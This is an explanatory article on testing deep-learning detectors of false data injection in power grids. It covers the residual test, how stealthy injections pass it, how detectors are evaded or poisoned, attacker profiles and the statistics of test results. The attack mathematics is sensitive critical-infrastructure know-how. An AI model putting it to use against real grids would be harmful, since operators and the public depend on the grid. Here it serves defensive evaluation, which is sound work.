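# Worst-case threat models and penetration testing for deep-learning detectors in power systems

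## Learned detectors in power systems and the attacks they face

A learned detector is a model trained on data, often a neural network, that labels measurements from a power grid, or the network traffic that carries them, as normal or attacked. Interest in such detectors grew after 2009, when three computer scientists showed that the standard check on meter readings misses some false readings, and that an attacker can calculate which ones. Learned detectors are meant to catch these readings, but testing is needed to find out whether they still do when the attacker knows about them. A worst-case threat model describes the most capable attacker the defender will consider by setting out what this attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. In penetration testing, an authorised team takes the attacker's place and attempts the attack.

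### Meters, software and operators

Most of a grid's meters sit in substations and power plants. A remote terminal unit, a small computer on the site, collects their readings (the voltage on a line, the power flowing through it, whether a breaker is open) and sends them to a control centre. There, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers a new set every few seconds or minutes. The control centre sends commands back through the same equipment. All of this is operational technology, a term that NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* uses for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

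Raw readings are noisy and cover only part of the grid, so the control centre runs a state estimator, a program that fits one consistent set of voltages and power flows to all the readings. Other programs use this estimate. Contingency analysis works out which lines would overload if a given line or generator failed next. Optimal power flow and economic dispatch, which *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also places downstream of the estimator, determine how much each plant should produce. Operators act on the results and the alarms.

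The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 North American blackout, illustrates how much depends on this chain, even without an attacker. Shortly after noon, the estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator, produced a badly fitting solution because its model still listed an out-of-service line as working. An analyst fixed the error but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on. A second line then tripped, and because the model did not register this outage either, the estimator could not solve. It returned to full operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. Until then, MISO could not warn anyone that northern Ohio was one failure away from overload. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility, had also stalled at about 14:14. Nobody in its control room realised this for more than an hour, and the operators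 discounted telephone calls from better-informed neighbours because they were relying on outdated information.

Losing these tools is usually survivable. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), a review by the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, counted 220 reported losses of control-centre functions in three years, 103 of them losses of the estimator or of contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none interrupted power to customers. But in such cases someone generally notices that the tool is down. When MISO's estimator failed in 2003, for example, it visibly produced a poor fit and then no solution. An estimator that converges with a good fit on a false estimate of the grid's state gives operators no reason to investigate.

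### State estimation and the residual test

The state of a grid consists of the voltage magnitude and the phase angle (the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference) at every bus, a bus being a node where lines, generators and loads meet. From the state and the properties of the lines, every power flow follows. Write x for the n unknown state variables and z for the m meter readings, with m larger than n. In the simplest model

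z = Hx + e

where e is the measurement error and H is a matrix of m rows and n columns. Each entry of H gives the change in one reading per unit change in one state variable. The grid's topology and the impedances of its lines determine H. This linear version goes by the name of the DC model, although the current is alternating. It fixes all voltage magnitudes at their nominal value and neglects resistance, which leaves only the angles to estimate.

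With more readings than unknowns, no x will usually satisfy every equation. Weighted least squares picks the x that makes the sum of squared mismatches smallest, after dividing each mismatch by the error that engineers expect of that meter. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix holding the reciprocal of each meter's error variance. What remains, r = z − Hx̂, is the residual. The residual test raises an alarm when the length of r exceeds a threshold τ. If meter errors follow the normal distribution, the weighted square of that length follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so an engineer can choose τ to give any desired false-alarm rate. A common companion, the largest-normalised-residual test, looks at the readings one at a time and singles out the worst.

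An example with one unknown state and three meters shows how the test works. Let H = (1, 1, 2), so the first two meters read the state directly and the third reads twice its value. Let the true state be 1 and the meters be perfect. If the meters are weighted equally, the estimate of the state is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2), untouched | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
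| (1.5, 1, 2), first reading raised by 0.5 | 1.08 | (0.42, −0.08, −0.17) | 0.46 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 3), with (0.5, 0.5, 1) added | 1.5 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Raising one reading hardly changes the estimate and leaves a residual of about 0.46, mostly at the faulty meter. The test was designed for this situation, where a broken meter's reading is inconsistent with those of the working meters around it. In the last row, all three readings are wrong and the estimate is wrong by half, but the residual is zero.

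### Stealthy injection

The last row is a stealthy false data injection. This attack alters meter readings so that operators or software see a false state, and it is stealthy because the altered readings agree with one another. Let a be the vector of changes to the readings. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the journal version of their 2009 paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved in general that if a = Hc for some vector c, and the original readings pass the residual test, then the altered readings pass it too. The estimator is linear and returns c when applied to Hc, so the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals the old one, z − Hx̂. Because c can be any vector, the attack can shift the estimate by any amount.

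Protecting meters helps against this attack, but a stricter threshold does not, because the attack leaves the residual unchanged. In the three-meter example, every nonzero c alters every reading, so an attacker who controls only two meters cannot stay stealthy. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a stealthy injection, while with fewer it depends on which meters they are. Large grids are easier to attack than the example, because each reading depends only on the few buses nearby. In simulations on the IEEE 300-bus system, a published model grid that researchers use as a benchmark, controlling ten of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one chosen state variable.

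Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes with every maintenance job and outage and which normally only the control centre holds. The attacker must also tamper with meters inside fenced substations, or with their data before it reaches the control centre. Intruders have reached grid control systems before. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2015 and 2016 intrusions in Ukraine as the leading real cases. Access alone is not enough to carry out the attack, though, and an experienced operator may notice that the resulting picture of the grid looks odd.

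An attack can also change the residual and still pass, as long as the residual stays below the threshold. Suppose τ is 0.3 in the example, to allow for meter noise. Raising only the third reading by 0.5 produces a residual of 0.29, which passes, and moves the estimate to 1.17. Liu and colleagues call attacks that use this tolerance generalised false data injection attacks. They need less coordination than exact attacks, or do more damage with the same access.

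Real estimators mostly use the full AC equations, which replace the matrix H with a nonlinear function h that includes voltage magnitudes and reactive power. In the AC version of the attack, the attacker picks a false state xₐ and adds a = h(xₐ) − h(x) to the readings, which is the difference between the readings xₐ would produce and those the present state x produces. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) restates the result with the estimated state in place of x, and the residual is again unchanged. The AC attack is harder because h is nonlinear, so a depends on the grid's current operating point, and the attacker needs the present state of the target area as well as the network model.

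An attack computed with the DC model generally leaves a visible residual in an AC estimator. Boyaci, Umunnakwe and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks*, therefore criticized most earlier detection work for assuming the DC model, because it could not show that its test attacks were stealthy. Ordinary AC bad-data tools might have caught those attacks without a learned detector. Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation*, used the AC model to give defenders a graph algorithm that finds which measurements, and how many, an attacker has to alter to stay hidden. They also noted that buses where no power enters or leaves the grid help the defender.

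*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) examines how much inside knowledge the attack requires. The readings that some valid state could produce form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible readings. The residual measures the distance from that surface, and a stealthy injection moves the readings along it. On simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses, Xiao and Weng approximated the surface from historical measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations, without the parameters of the particular network. Keeping the network model secret therefore gives less protection than Liu and colleagues' list of requirements suggests, at least where past measurements have leaked. Refining a residual test will not remove this blind spot, because the test measures only distance from the surface.

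### What learned detectors add

After a perfect stealthy injection, the control centre has exactly the readings that a healthy grid in a different state would produce, so a physical consistency check cannot distinguish the two cases. Comparing the estimated state with past states can. If the state in the three-meter example has stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 for years, an estimate of 1.5 is suspicious even though its residual is zero.

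Statistical methods for judging plausibility existed before neural networks became the dominant approach. Kalman filters predict the next state and flag measurements that differ too much from the prediction, and cumulative-sum tests add up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold. Wang, Tindemans and colleagues (2020) argue in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* that such methods can depend on measurements following a specified distribution, or on limits to how many measurements the attacker changes. The normal states of a real grid do not fit the standard distributions well. A model that learns the patterns from records does not need them to be specified by hand.

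The attacks a detector can catch depend first on the data it reads. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) separates this data into three layers. The headers of network messages show the structure and timing of the traffic, meaning which devices communicate, how often, and with what type of message. The payloads contain the reported values. The physical measurements, taken together, show the state of the grid. If an attacker changes only a value inside a payload, a detector that reads only headers cannot detect the change, however large its neural network. In real traffic under IEC 60870-5-104, a widely used telecontrol protocol, the detector that Hoque and colleagues trained on network features caught 87 to 98% of the attacks that disturbed the structure of the traffic, but only 11 to 35% of those that manipulated values. *FDIFormer*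 (2026), whose models process sequences of packets as text, reports a similar difficulty with GOOSE, a messaging standard for equipment inside substations. Attacks that altered the payload but kept the packet structure intact were the hardest for every model it compared.

A detector that reads both network traffic and physical measurements can catch more kinds of attack than one that reads only one of them. Hoque and colleagues' detector takes 22 physical and 12 network features from each half-second window. Those features still show no sign of an attack when the traffic looks ordinary and the false measurements describe a plausible state.

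Detectors also differ in how they learn. Classifiers train on examples labelled normal or attacked, and researchers have tried most of the standard kinds, including decision trees, support vector machines, and plain and convolutional neural networks. Labelled attacks are scarce because attacks on real grids are rare and utilities are reluctant to share data, so researchers simulate attacks for training. A classifier can then score well on the kinds of attack its developers thought of, but its performance on other kinds is unknown.

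Autoencoders can be trained without attack data. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. If it is trained only on normal records, it learns to reconstruct normal patterns, and a large reconstruction error suggests an abnormal input. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder that compresses 339 readings to 32 numbers, using 26,197 simulated hourly snapshots of the IEEE 118-bus grid. They set the alarm threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on additional normal data.

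Xiao and Weng class autoencoder detectors with the residual tests, under the same limit, whereas Wang and colleagues offer theirs as a remedy for it. The two positions are compatible because they concern different sets of operating states. Physics allows any balanced combination of loads and generation, but Wang and colleagues' training data contain only the much smaller set in which generators meet the load at least cost. Their autoencoder will therefore reconstruct a physically consistent attack poorly, and so expose it, if the attack distributes generation unusually, but it will miss one that also follows the usual pattern. How much this narrows the attacker's choice depends on how regular the grid's normal operation is. Operation is very regular in a simulation that always dispatches at least cost, and probably less so in real grids, which have outages and manual interventions.

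Graph neural networks build the grid's layout into the model, with buses as nodes and lines as edges, so that it relates each reading to those of its electrical neighbours. Boyaci and colleagues reported that their graph neural network beat the best earlier detectors by 3 to 4 percentage points of F1, a combined score explained below, on grids of 14, 118 and 300 buses. Sequence models, such as recurrent networks and transformers, use the order of events in time, which helps them detect sudden jumps more than gradual changes. Recent designs combine the two approaches. Abdulin and Narimani (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework*, use a transformer with two kinds of graph filter and reach an F1 of up to 93.91% on the 118- and 300-bus systems. Such scores measure performance on attacks that the researchers generated in advance, so they are little evidence of how a detector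 would perform against an attacker who designs the attack with that detector in mind.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing a detector's inputs at the time of use so that it misses an attack. Every detector draws a boundary between normal and attacked inputs, and an attacker who can work out roughly where it lies can aim for the normal side. In the three-meter example, a detector that tolerates states up to 1.1 will pass a stealthy injection that moves the estimate to 1.08, but the attacker gives up most of the effect to avoid detection. This tradeoff is unavoidable with one state variable but may be avoidable with several hundred, because the attacker can hold the harmful part of the error fixed and adjust the rest until the whole looks ordinary. Simulated attacks of this kind have succeeded against grid detectors. Boyaci and colleagues include a version of the tradeoff in the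 attacks they generate for testing, weighing the size of the false shift in the state against the size of the changes to the readings.

An attacker must therefore evade both the residual test and the learned detector. A change that fools the detector may well fail the residual test, because altered meter readings must obey the power-flow equations to pass it. Attackers have more freedom in image recognition, where much of the research on evasion began, because they can alter pixels more or less at will.

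In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector learns to miss attacks. An autoencoder like that of Wang and colleagues can be poisoned in two ways. Manipulated records in the training data teach the model to reconstruct such records, and manipulated records in the data used to set the threshold raise the threshold. The attacker needs access to the measurement archive and must wait until the next round of training. The resulting blind spot lasts until someone retrains the detector on clean data. Retraining is hard to avoid because loads and networks change over the years, and a detector trained on old data becomes outdated.

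### Measuring a detector

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do. A detector scores each case and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold can make either rate arbitrarily good at the expense of the other, so a detection rate is almost meaningless without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

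Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms in a control room. A detector that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 14 false alarms a day. A rate of 5%, which Hoque and colleagues use as a common target in several comparisons, would produce 72. Longer windows reduce the number of alarms because the detector makes fewer decisions. Their traffic detector judges two minutes at a time, so its 2.4% rate would produce about 17 a day. The residual test has a milder version of the same problem, raising about three false alarms a day if it runs every five minutes with a threshold set for a 1% rate. Somebody has to investigate each alarm, on most days without finding an attacker, and might eventually stop checking.

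Many papers instead report a single score, such as macro-F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the detection rate). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare type of attack counts as much as a common one, which is useful when there are many types. However, precision, and therefore macro-F1, depends on how common attacks are in the test data. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a macro-F1 of about 0.94 on 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked cases. If the same detector makes one decision a minute and one minute a week is attacked, it raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and its macro-F1 falls to about 0.51. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat macro-F1 as a summary and ask readers to rely on the detection rate for each type of attack, the false-alarm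 rate and the detection delay.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. It matters most for attacks that build up gradually, and it has to be interpreted together with the speed of the attack. If the alarm comes after twenty readings, a false shift in a phase angle has reached 10 degrees when the attacker adds 0.5 degrees per reading, but only 0.4 degrees when the attacker adds 0.02 degrees per reading.

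The central measure in testing against a deliberate attacker is degradation, which is how much lower the detection rate is for attacks built to evade the detector than for ordinary attacks, at the same false-alarm rate. If a detector catches 95% of ordinary attacks and 60% of evasive ones, both at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the degradation is 35 percentage points. The false-alarm rate must be fixed because a tester could otherwise recover the lost detections by lowering the threshold, leaving operators to deal with the extra alarms.

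## Defining the worst-case attacker and reading a test result as a bound

A measured degradation of 35 percentage points reflects only the attacks that the testers tried. A team with more time or a better search might have found attacks that degraded the detector by 50 points. To turn the measurement into a limit on how badly the detector can fail, a utility has to write down what the attacker can do, and then show that no attack within those limits causes greater degradation. Writing down the limits takes a page or two, but showing that no attack does worse is much harder, and an ordinary search for attacks cannot do it.

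### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, supplies the usual vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued this taxonomy in March 2025. It separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to data, from generative AI, which produces things like text and images. A grid detector is predictive, and the taxonomy classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

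The attack stage is either training, when an attacker can poison the detector, or deployment, when an attacker can evade it. The categories of attacker goals come from computer security. An integrity violation makes the model give the answers the attacker wants, an availability breakdown denies others timely and reliable use of it, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. A missed attack on the grid is an integrity violation. Flooding the control room with false alarms until the operators mute the detector is harder to classify, because the false alarms are an integrity violation but muting the detector makes it unavailable. A leak of the model does the grid no direct harm, but an attacker with a copy can test attacks on it in private.

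Vassilev and colleagues list attacker capabilities that include control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the testing data, their term for the data the model receives in use. Query access lets the attacker submit inputs and see the model's outputs. They also list "label limit", a restriction on whether an attacker who tampers with training records can change their labels. Evasion requires control of the testing data, which on a grid means the meter readings or the messages that carry them.

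A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and any defences. White-box attacks therefore include adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular detector and its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though some can query the model. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and justify white-box testing as a way to measure a system against the worst case. They also give each class of attack a code (NISTAML.022 for evasion, NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion, NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning), which a utility and its vendor can use to check that they mean the same attack.

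In November 2026 NIST published a draft successor to the 2025 edition, with the same title and lead authors (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026), and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) described the draft as focusing on agentic systems, meaning AI that acts through software tools, within the same hierarchy of goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition is still the latest final one, and a grid detector's threat model that uses its terms will probably need little revision.

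The taxonomy has to apply to photographs and spam as well as meter readings, so none of its dimensions covers the laws of power flow. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends heavily on the organisation and the use, so a utility has to supply both the power-flow constraints and the acceptable risk level itself.

### Writing the threat model

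A usable threat model for a grid detector has eight fields: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the grid, knowledge of the detector, the meters and data within reach, the number of queries, the perturbation budget, the time available, and the physical constraints that altered readings must satisfy.

The attacker's goal has to be measurable, because the surest way to evade any detector is to attack less. A tester needs a goal such as "make the estimated flow on a chosen line at least 20% lower than the true flow for 30 minutes, with no alarm from the residual test or the detector", rather than "mislead the operators". Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a measure, the change of attack intensity, of how much of the original attack survives the adjustments made to evade detection. A value near one means that the attacker's purpose is largely intact. In the studies they review, attacks that evaded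 detection more often generally had lower values. A test that counts evasions without checking the remaining effect therefore exaggerates the danger.

The threat model needs separate entries for knowledge of the grid and knowledge of the detector because different people hold them. A protection engineer may know every line impedance without knowing that the detector exists, and a data scientist at the vendor who knows the detector's parameters may know nothing about this week's outages. Dating each entry also helps, because a network model copied in March still shows a line in service that went out in April, and the detector's parameters change whenever the utility retrains it.

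What an attacker can reach depends more on the communication network than on the grid. An intruder who controls a substation's gateway can alter any reading that passes through it, regardless of its electrical importance. The threat model should list which readings the attacker can change and which they can only see. It should also cover the detector's other inputs, such as breaker positions or traffic statistics, and the archive from which the utility draws its training data.

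An attacker can query an online image classifier by sending it a picture and getting back a label. An outsider who wanted to query a control centre's detector would instead have to alter a live reading and guess from the operators' behaviour whether an alarm had gone off. Each alarm risks discovery, so the outsider could realistically make only a few queries. But an attacker who steals a copy of the detector can query it without limit, and old outputs can partly replace new queries. For example, in *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows one area of the grid, holds past outputs of the detector and makes no queries. They also limit how many readings the attacker changes and by how much.

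The perturbation budget sets those limits on number and size. In image recognition, it is usually based on what a person would fail to notice. De Benito Delgado (2022), in *Certified error rates for neural networks*, uses the example of changing each pixel by at most 10/255. That reasoning does not apply to meters, because nobody reads a thousand raw values a minute and a large false value is as easy to send as a small one. A budget for a grid should be based on the checks that would catch a large change, such as limits on a reading's range or rate of change, comparison with a protected meter, or an operator's sense of what a line normally carries. The entry must also specify what the budget measures, because a 5% limit allows different attacks depending on whether it applies to the meter readings, the estimated state or the detector's processed inputs.

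Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that grid monitoring runs continuously for years, which often gives an intruder ample opportunity to study both the detector and the physical system before attacking. A patient attacker can also introduce a false value very slowly, or wait for an operating condition in which the detector is weak.

For the physical constraints, the entry should name the grid model, the residual test and the test's threshold, which determines how far a generalised false data injection can depart from the model's equations. Hoque and colleagues call an attack physics-feasible when its readings form a valid operating point of the model in use, and "AC-stealthy" when it also passes an estimator based on the full AC equations. An attack computed with the DC model is usually only physics-feasible.

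### One utility and three attackers

A hypothetical transmission utility has 300 buses and 1,100 readings, and its estimator and detector run once a minute. The attacker wants to cause a 20% error in the estimate of one line's flow for 30 minutes. The altered readings must pass the AC residual test at the utility's threshold. The attacker's goal and this requirement stay fixed while the other fields of the threat model vary.

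| Field | Outsider | Intruder in the control network | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the grid | Public maps, rough line data | Network model, one month old | Current model, topology and outages |
| Knowledge of the detector | That one exists | Architecture and a year of past alarms | Parameters, threshold and training data |
| Readings within reach | 12, from one substation | 60, through one data concentrator | All but 40 that use a separate authenticated channel |
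| Queries | None | About 20, on the live system | Unlimited, on a copy |
| Perturbation budget | 12 readings, within range limits | 60 readings, within range and rate limits | 1,060 readings, within range and rate limits |
| Time | Weeks | Six months | Years, including several retrainings |
| NIST class | Black-box evasion | Gray-box evasion | White-box evasion, possibly poisoning |

An attacker's reach determines which manipulations they can carry out. Knowledge, queries and preparation time help them find the harmful ones but do not make new ones possible. An intruder who controls sixty readings can send the same false values whether or not the detector's parameters have leaked. If a utility proves that no combination of those sixty values evades the detector, the result holds however much the intruder knows. A black-box test that finds no evasion shows only that one poorly informed searcher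 failed to find an attack that may well exist.

The outsider's twelve readings may not allow any stealthy injection that affects the chosen line. The utility can check this from the grid model, for instance with Hug and Giampapa's graph algorithm. If the readings allow no such injection, the utility does not need to test the detector against this attacker.

A sensible worst case is often an attacker with the intruder's reach and the insider's knowledge. The utility can inspect the equipment that limits reach, but it can seldom be sure that nobody has copied a file. Xiao and Weng's work on estimating the surface of valid readings from past data suggests that an attacker can sometimes manage without the file. The full insider is a separate case because this attacker can write to the training archive and so change the detector itself. Tests of the current detector provide no information about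 the one produced by retraining on poisoned data.

### Feasible and relaxed sets

The feasible set contains every manipulation that the threat model and the physics of the grid allow. For a real network, the AC equations make this set curved, the tolerance of the residual test gives it some thickness, and the attacker's limited reach restricts it in most directions. Calculations over such a shape are slow or impossible, so analysts often replace it with a relaxed set, which is larger and mathematically simpler. A common choice is a box, in which each reading can move up or down by up to a fixed amount, regardless of the other readings.

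The three-meter grid shows how this can go wrong. Two of its meters read the state and the third reads twice the state. The untouched readings are (1, 1, 2), and the residual test tolerates a residual of up to 0.3. Suppose an analyst draws a box that lets each reading move by up to 0.5. The change (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) lies inside the box but leaves a residual of about 0.76, so the residual test catches it. Including it only makes the analysis less precise. The serious problem is that the box excludes the stealthy injection (0.5, 0.5, 1), which moves the third reading by 1. A proof that the detector raises an alarm for everything inside the box would not cover this attack.

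The box must extend beyond this injection to contain every attack that shifts the estimate by up to 0.5 and passes the residual test. The test's tolerance allows a further change of up to 0.27 in each of the first two readings and 0.17 in the third. The box must therefore allow changes of 0.78, 0.78 and 1.18, rounded up so that no such attack falls outside.

The enlarged box includes the case where the attacker changes nothing, so a detector that raised an alarm for everything in the box would have to raise one on untouched readings. The relaxed set must therefore keep the attacker's goal as a condition, for example that the estimate moves by at least 0.3. In the DC model, this condition is linear in the changes to the readings, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and makes the set no harder to handle: (a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃)/6 ≥ 0.3.

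The safest way to build a relaxed set is to start from the feasible one and drop or loosen its constraints one at a time. Each step can only enlarge the set, so it still contains the feasible one. An analyst who instead picks a convenient shape and assumes it is big enough may leave out feasible attacks. De Benito Delgado makes a similar criticism of image research, where budgets based on small changes to every pixel are mathematically convenient but exclude obvious attacks such as sticking a conspicuous patch on an object. The grid equivalent of the patch is a large change to a few readings, which is typical of stealthy injections.

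### The chain of bounds

Fix the detector's alarm threshold, and with it the false-alarm rate. Take a collection of attacked snapshots, each with its own feasible set and relaxed set, and measure degradation over the whole collection. Four quantities then stand in a fixed order:

found ≤ worst feasible ≤ worst relaxed ≤ certified

"Found" is the degradation from the best feasible attacks that the testers discovered, so it cannot exceed the worst feasible degradation. The worst relaxed degradation is at least as large as the worst feasible one, because the relaxed set includes every attack in the feasible set. "Certified" is the degradation that remains after an analyst has proved as many snapshots safe as possible, where a snapshot is safe if the detector raises an alarm for every manipulation in the relaxed set. A sound proof method may fail to certify a safe snapshot, but it never certifies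 an unsafe one, so any error in the certified figure makes it too pessimistic.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst degradation, because it shows that the detector can fail at least that badly. Another attack may do more damage, no matter how many attempts have failed. An upper bound requires either a proof or an exhaustive search, and either must cover a set that contains the feasible set. Trying many examples is not exhaustive, since just ten possible values for each of sixty readings give 10⁶⁰ combinations, and even those leave out everything between the ten values. Some methods cover a continuous range completely, but de Benito Delgado judges that they typically need too much computation to be practical for modern neural networks.

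Suppose a utility tests its detector on 1,000 attacked snapshots, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector flags 970 of them when the attacker does not try to evade it, and 610 when the testers use the best feasible attack they can find. An analyst proves that 450 will be flagged under every attack in the relaxed set.

| Quantity | Snapshots missed | Detection rate | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
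| Ordinary attacks | 30 | 97% | none |
| Best feasible attack found | 390 | 61% | 36 points |
| Worst feasible attack | 390 to 550 | 45% to 61% | 36 to 52 points |
| Not proved safe over the relaxed set | 550 | 45% | 52 points |

The worst-case detection rate on these snapshots is between 45% and 61%, and the degradation is between 36 and 52 percentage points. The 30 snapshots that the detector missed from the start count as missed throughout, because an attacker who already evades the detector can leave the attack unchanged.

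The range comes from 160 snapshots that survived every attack the testers tried but that the analyst could not prove safe. There may be a feasible attack on them that the testers did not find. The relaxed set may contain a manipulation that evades the detector but that no real attacker could carry out. Or the snapshots may be safe even over the relaxed set, but the proof method is too crude to show it. Searching the relaxed set for attacks, without the physical constraints it omits, helps to separate these possibilities. If the testers defeat the detector this way on 100 of the 160, no proof over that set can certify more than 510 snapshots, and even a perfect proof method would only lower the upper bound from 52 points to 46. To lower it further, the analyst has to restore some of the physical constraints. For the other 60 snapshots, a stronger attack or a stronger proof could still resolve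 their status.

De Benito Delgado describes image classifiers for which the attack and the proof both failed on some inputs. The attack had typically come close to succeeding on these undecided inputs, so it would be a mistake to give the detector half credit for such cases.

An upper bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. De Benito Delgado reviews an early proof method that certified fewer than 10% of test cases on networks trained specifically to resist attack, even with a very small budget. If a method certified 10% of the utility's snapshots, the bound would limit degradation to 87 points, which rules out almost nothing. How tight the bound can be depends on the proof method and the network.

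The detection rates in the example are averages over 1,000 moments, but a patient attacker can choose when to attack. Someone who knows the detector well enough to recognise the 390 weak snapshots can wait for one of them and face no risk of detection at that moment. The 450 certified snapshots are the only ones that an attacker gains nothing by waiting for. The goal in the threat model requires 30 minutes without an alarm, which helps the defender because the attacker has to evade the detector 30 times in a row, with false values that change smoothly enough not to attract attention. A test that matches this goal would use whole half-hour episodes and count an episode as detected if any of its snapshots raises an alarm. The chain also holds for episodes.

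### When a test without physics bounds real attacks

Physical constraints are tedious to encode, and some data sets lack the network model needed to encode them. A tester may therefore let the simulated attacker change the detector's inputs freely, reasoning that a real attacker must also obey physics and so can only do less damage. Hoque and colleagues, who tested a detector this way, write of such attackers that "within the same budget they bound the damage of any attack".

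That is true if the free changes include everything a real attacker could do and the search found the most damaging of them.

The phrase "within the same budget" makes the first condition true by definition, but only for attackers who stay within it. Hoque and colleagues allow each input to move by a tenth of its standard deviation. They report that, in the same data, the recorded false data injections pushed the variability of the current within a half-second window to about eleven standard deviations of its normal value. An attacker who can do that to an input has no physical reason to stop at a tenth of a standard deviation when adjusting the attack to evade the detector. The budget is reasonable for an experiment, but it isn't based on what an attacker can do, so the free changes may well exclude feasible ones, as the small box did in the three-meter example.

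The second condition is easier to overlook. The worst relaxed attack does at least as much damage as the worst feasible one, but a search may find only a weaker relaxed attack that does less damage than either. If a free search leaves the detector flagging 670 of the 1,000 snapshots, the tester might report a degradation of 30 points and call it a bound on real attacks, even though the feasible attack already found causes 36. Both numbers can be correct, because the free search missed the worst relaxed attack, which must cause at least 36 points of degradation. The choice of search made a large difference in Hoque and colleagues' results. With the same budget, a random search left the detector's macro-F1 at 0.79, while an adaptive search reduced it to 0.67. Without a proof, nobody can say how far below 0.67 a better search would reduce it.

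A free search that stops short of the maximum gives no lower bound on real damage either, because the manipulations it found may be physically impossible, so its result doesn't belong in the chain of bounds. It is still some reason for optimism if a strong, free attacker barely reduces a detector's performance, and the search can show which inputs the detector depends on most. A tester can also check each damaging manipulation against the grid model, and those that pass count as found attacks.

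Physics can greatly affect a test result. Zografopoulos and colleagues compared a standard method of fooling image classifiers with the same method applied to a detector of false data injection. Against images, the success rate rose quickly while the picture barely changed. Against the grid detector, the success rate stayed low as the changes grew, and the residual test raised an alarm before the attack became effective. Other researchers have since designed attacks that account for the residual test, and these evade both the test and the detector. The early failures therefore reflected the limits of a method borrowed from image classification and do not show that the residual test protects the detector.

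### Sampling error

The range of 45% to 61% is exact for the 1,000 snapshots in the test. A utility that wants to know about next year's snapshots has to treat the 1,000 as a sample.

Hoque and colleagues ran 50 trials at each of several attack speeds, and in some sets one of their detectors caught all 50. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in 50 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. So after 50 trials without a miss, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 6%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of trials. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in 50 raises the limit from 6% to 9%.

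These limits apply only to the attack used in the trials, repeated under randomly varying loads and meter noise, and not to a new attack. Hoque and colleagues' simulations of the 118-bus grid provide an example, using a detector that measures how far the estimated state lies from the usual pattern of states. When the false phase angle grew by 0.05 degrees per step, the detector caught all 50 attacks. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 24 of 50. Catching another 5,000 attacks at the faster rate would have reduced sampling error, lowering the 6% limit to less than 0.1%, but would not have shown how the detector performs at the slower rate.

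Testing several attacks creates a smaller statistical problem. Suppose a team tries 20 variants, with 50 trials each, and the detector never misses. The 6% limit holds for any one variant chosen in advance, but an attacker will choose the most effective one. The team therefore needs a limit that holds for all 20 at once, which is about 11% at 95% confidence. If the detector does miss some attacks and the team reports the most damaging variant, the measured success rate will tend to be too high because some of that success was luck. The team should test that variant again on fresh snapshots before quoting a figure.

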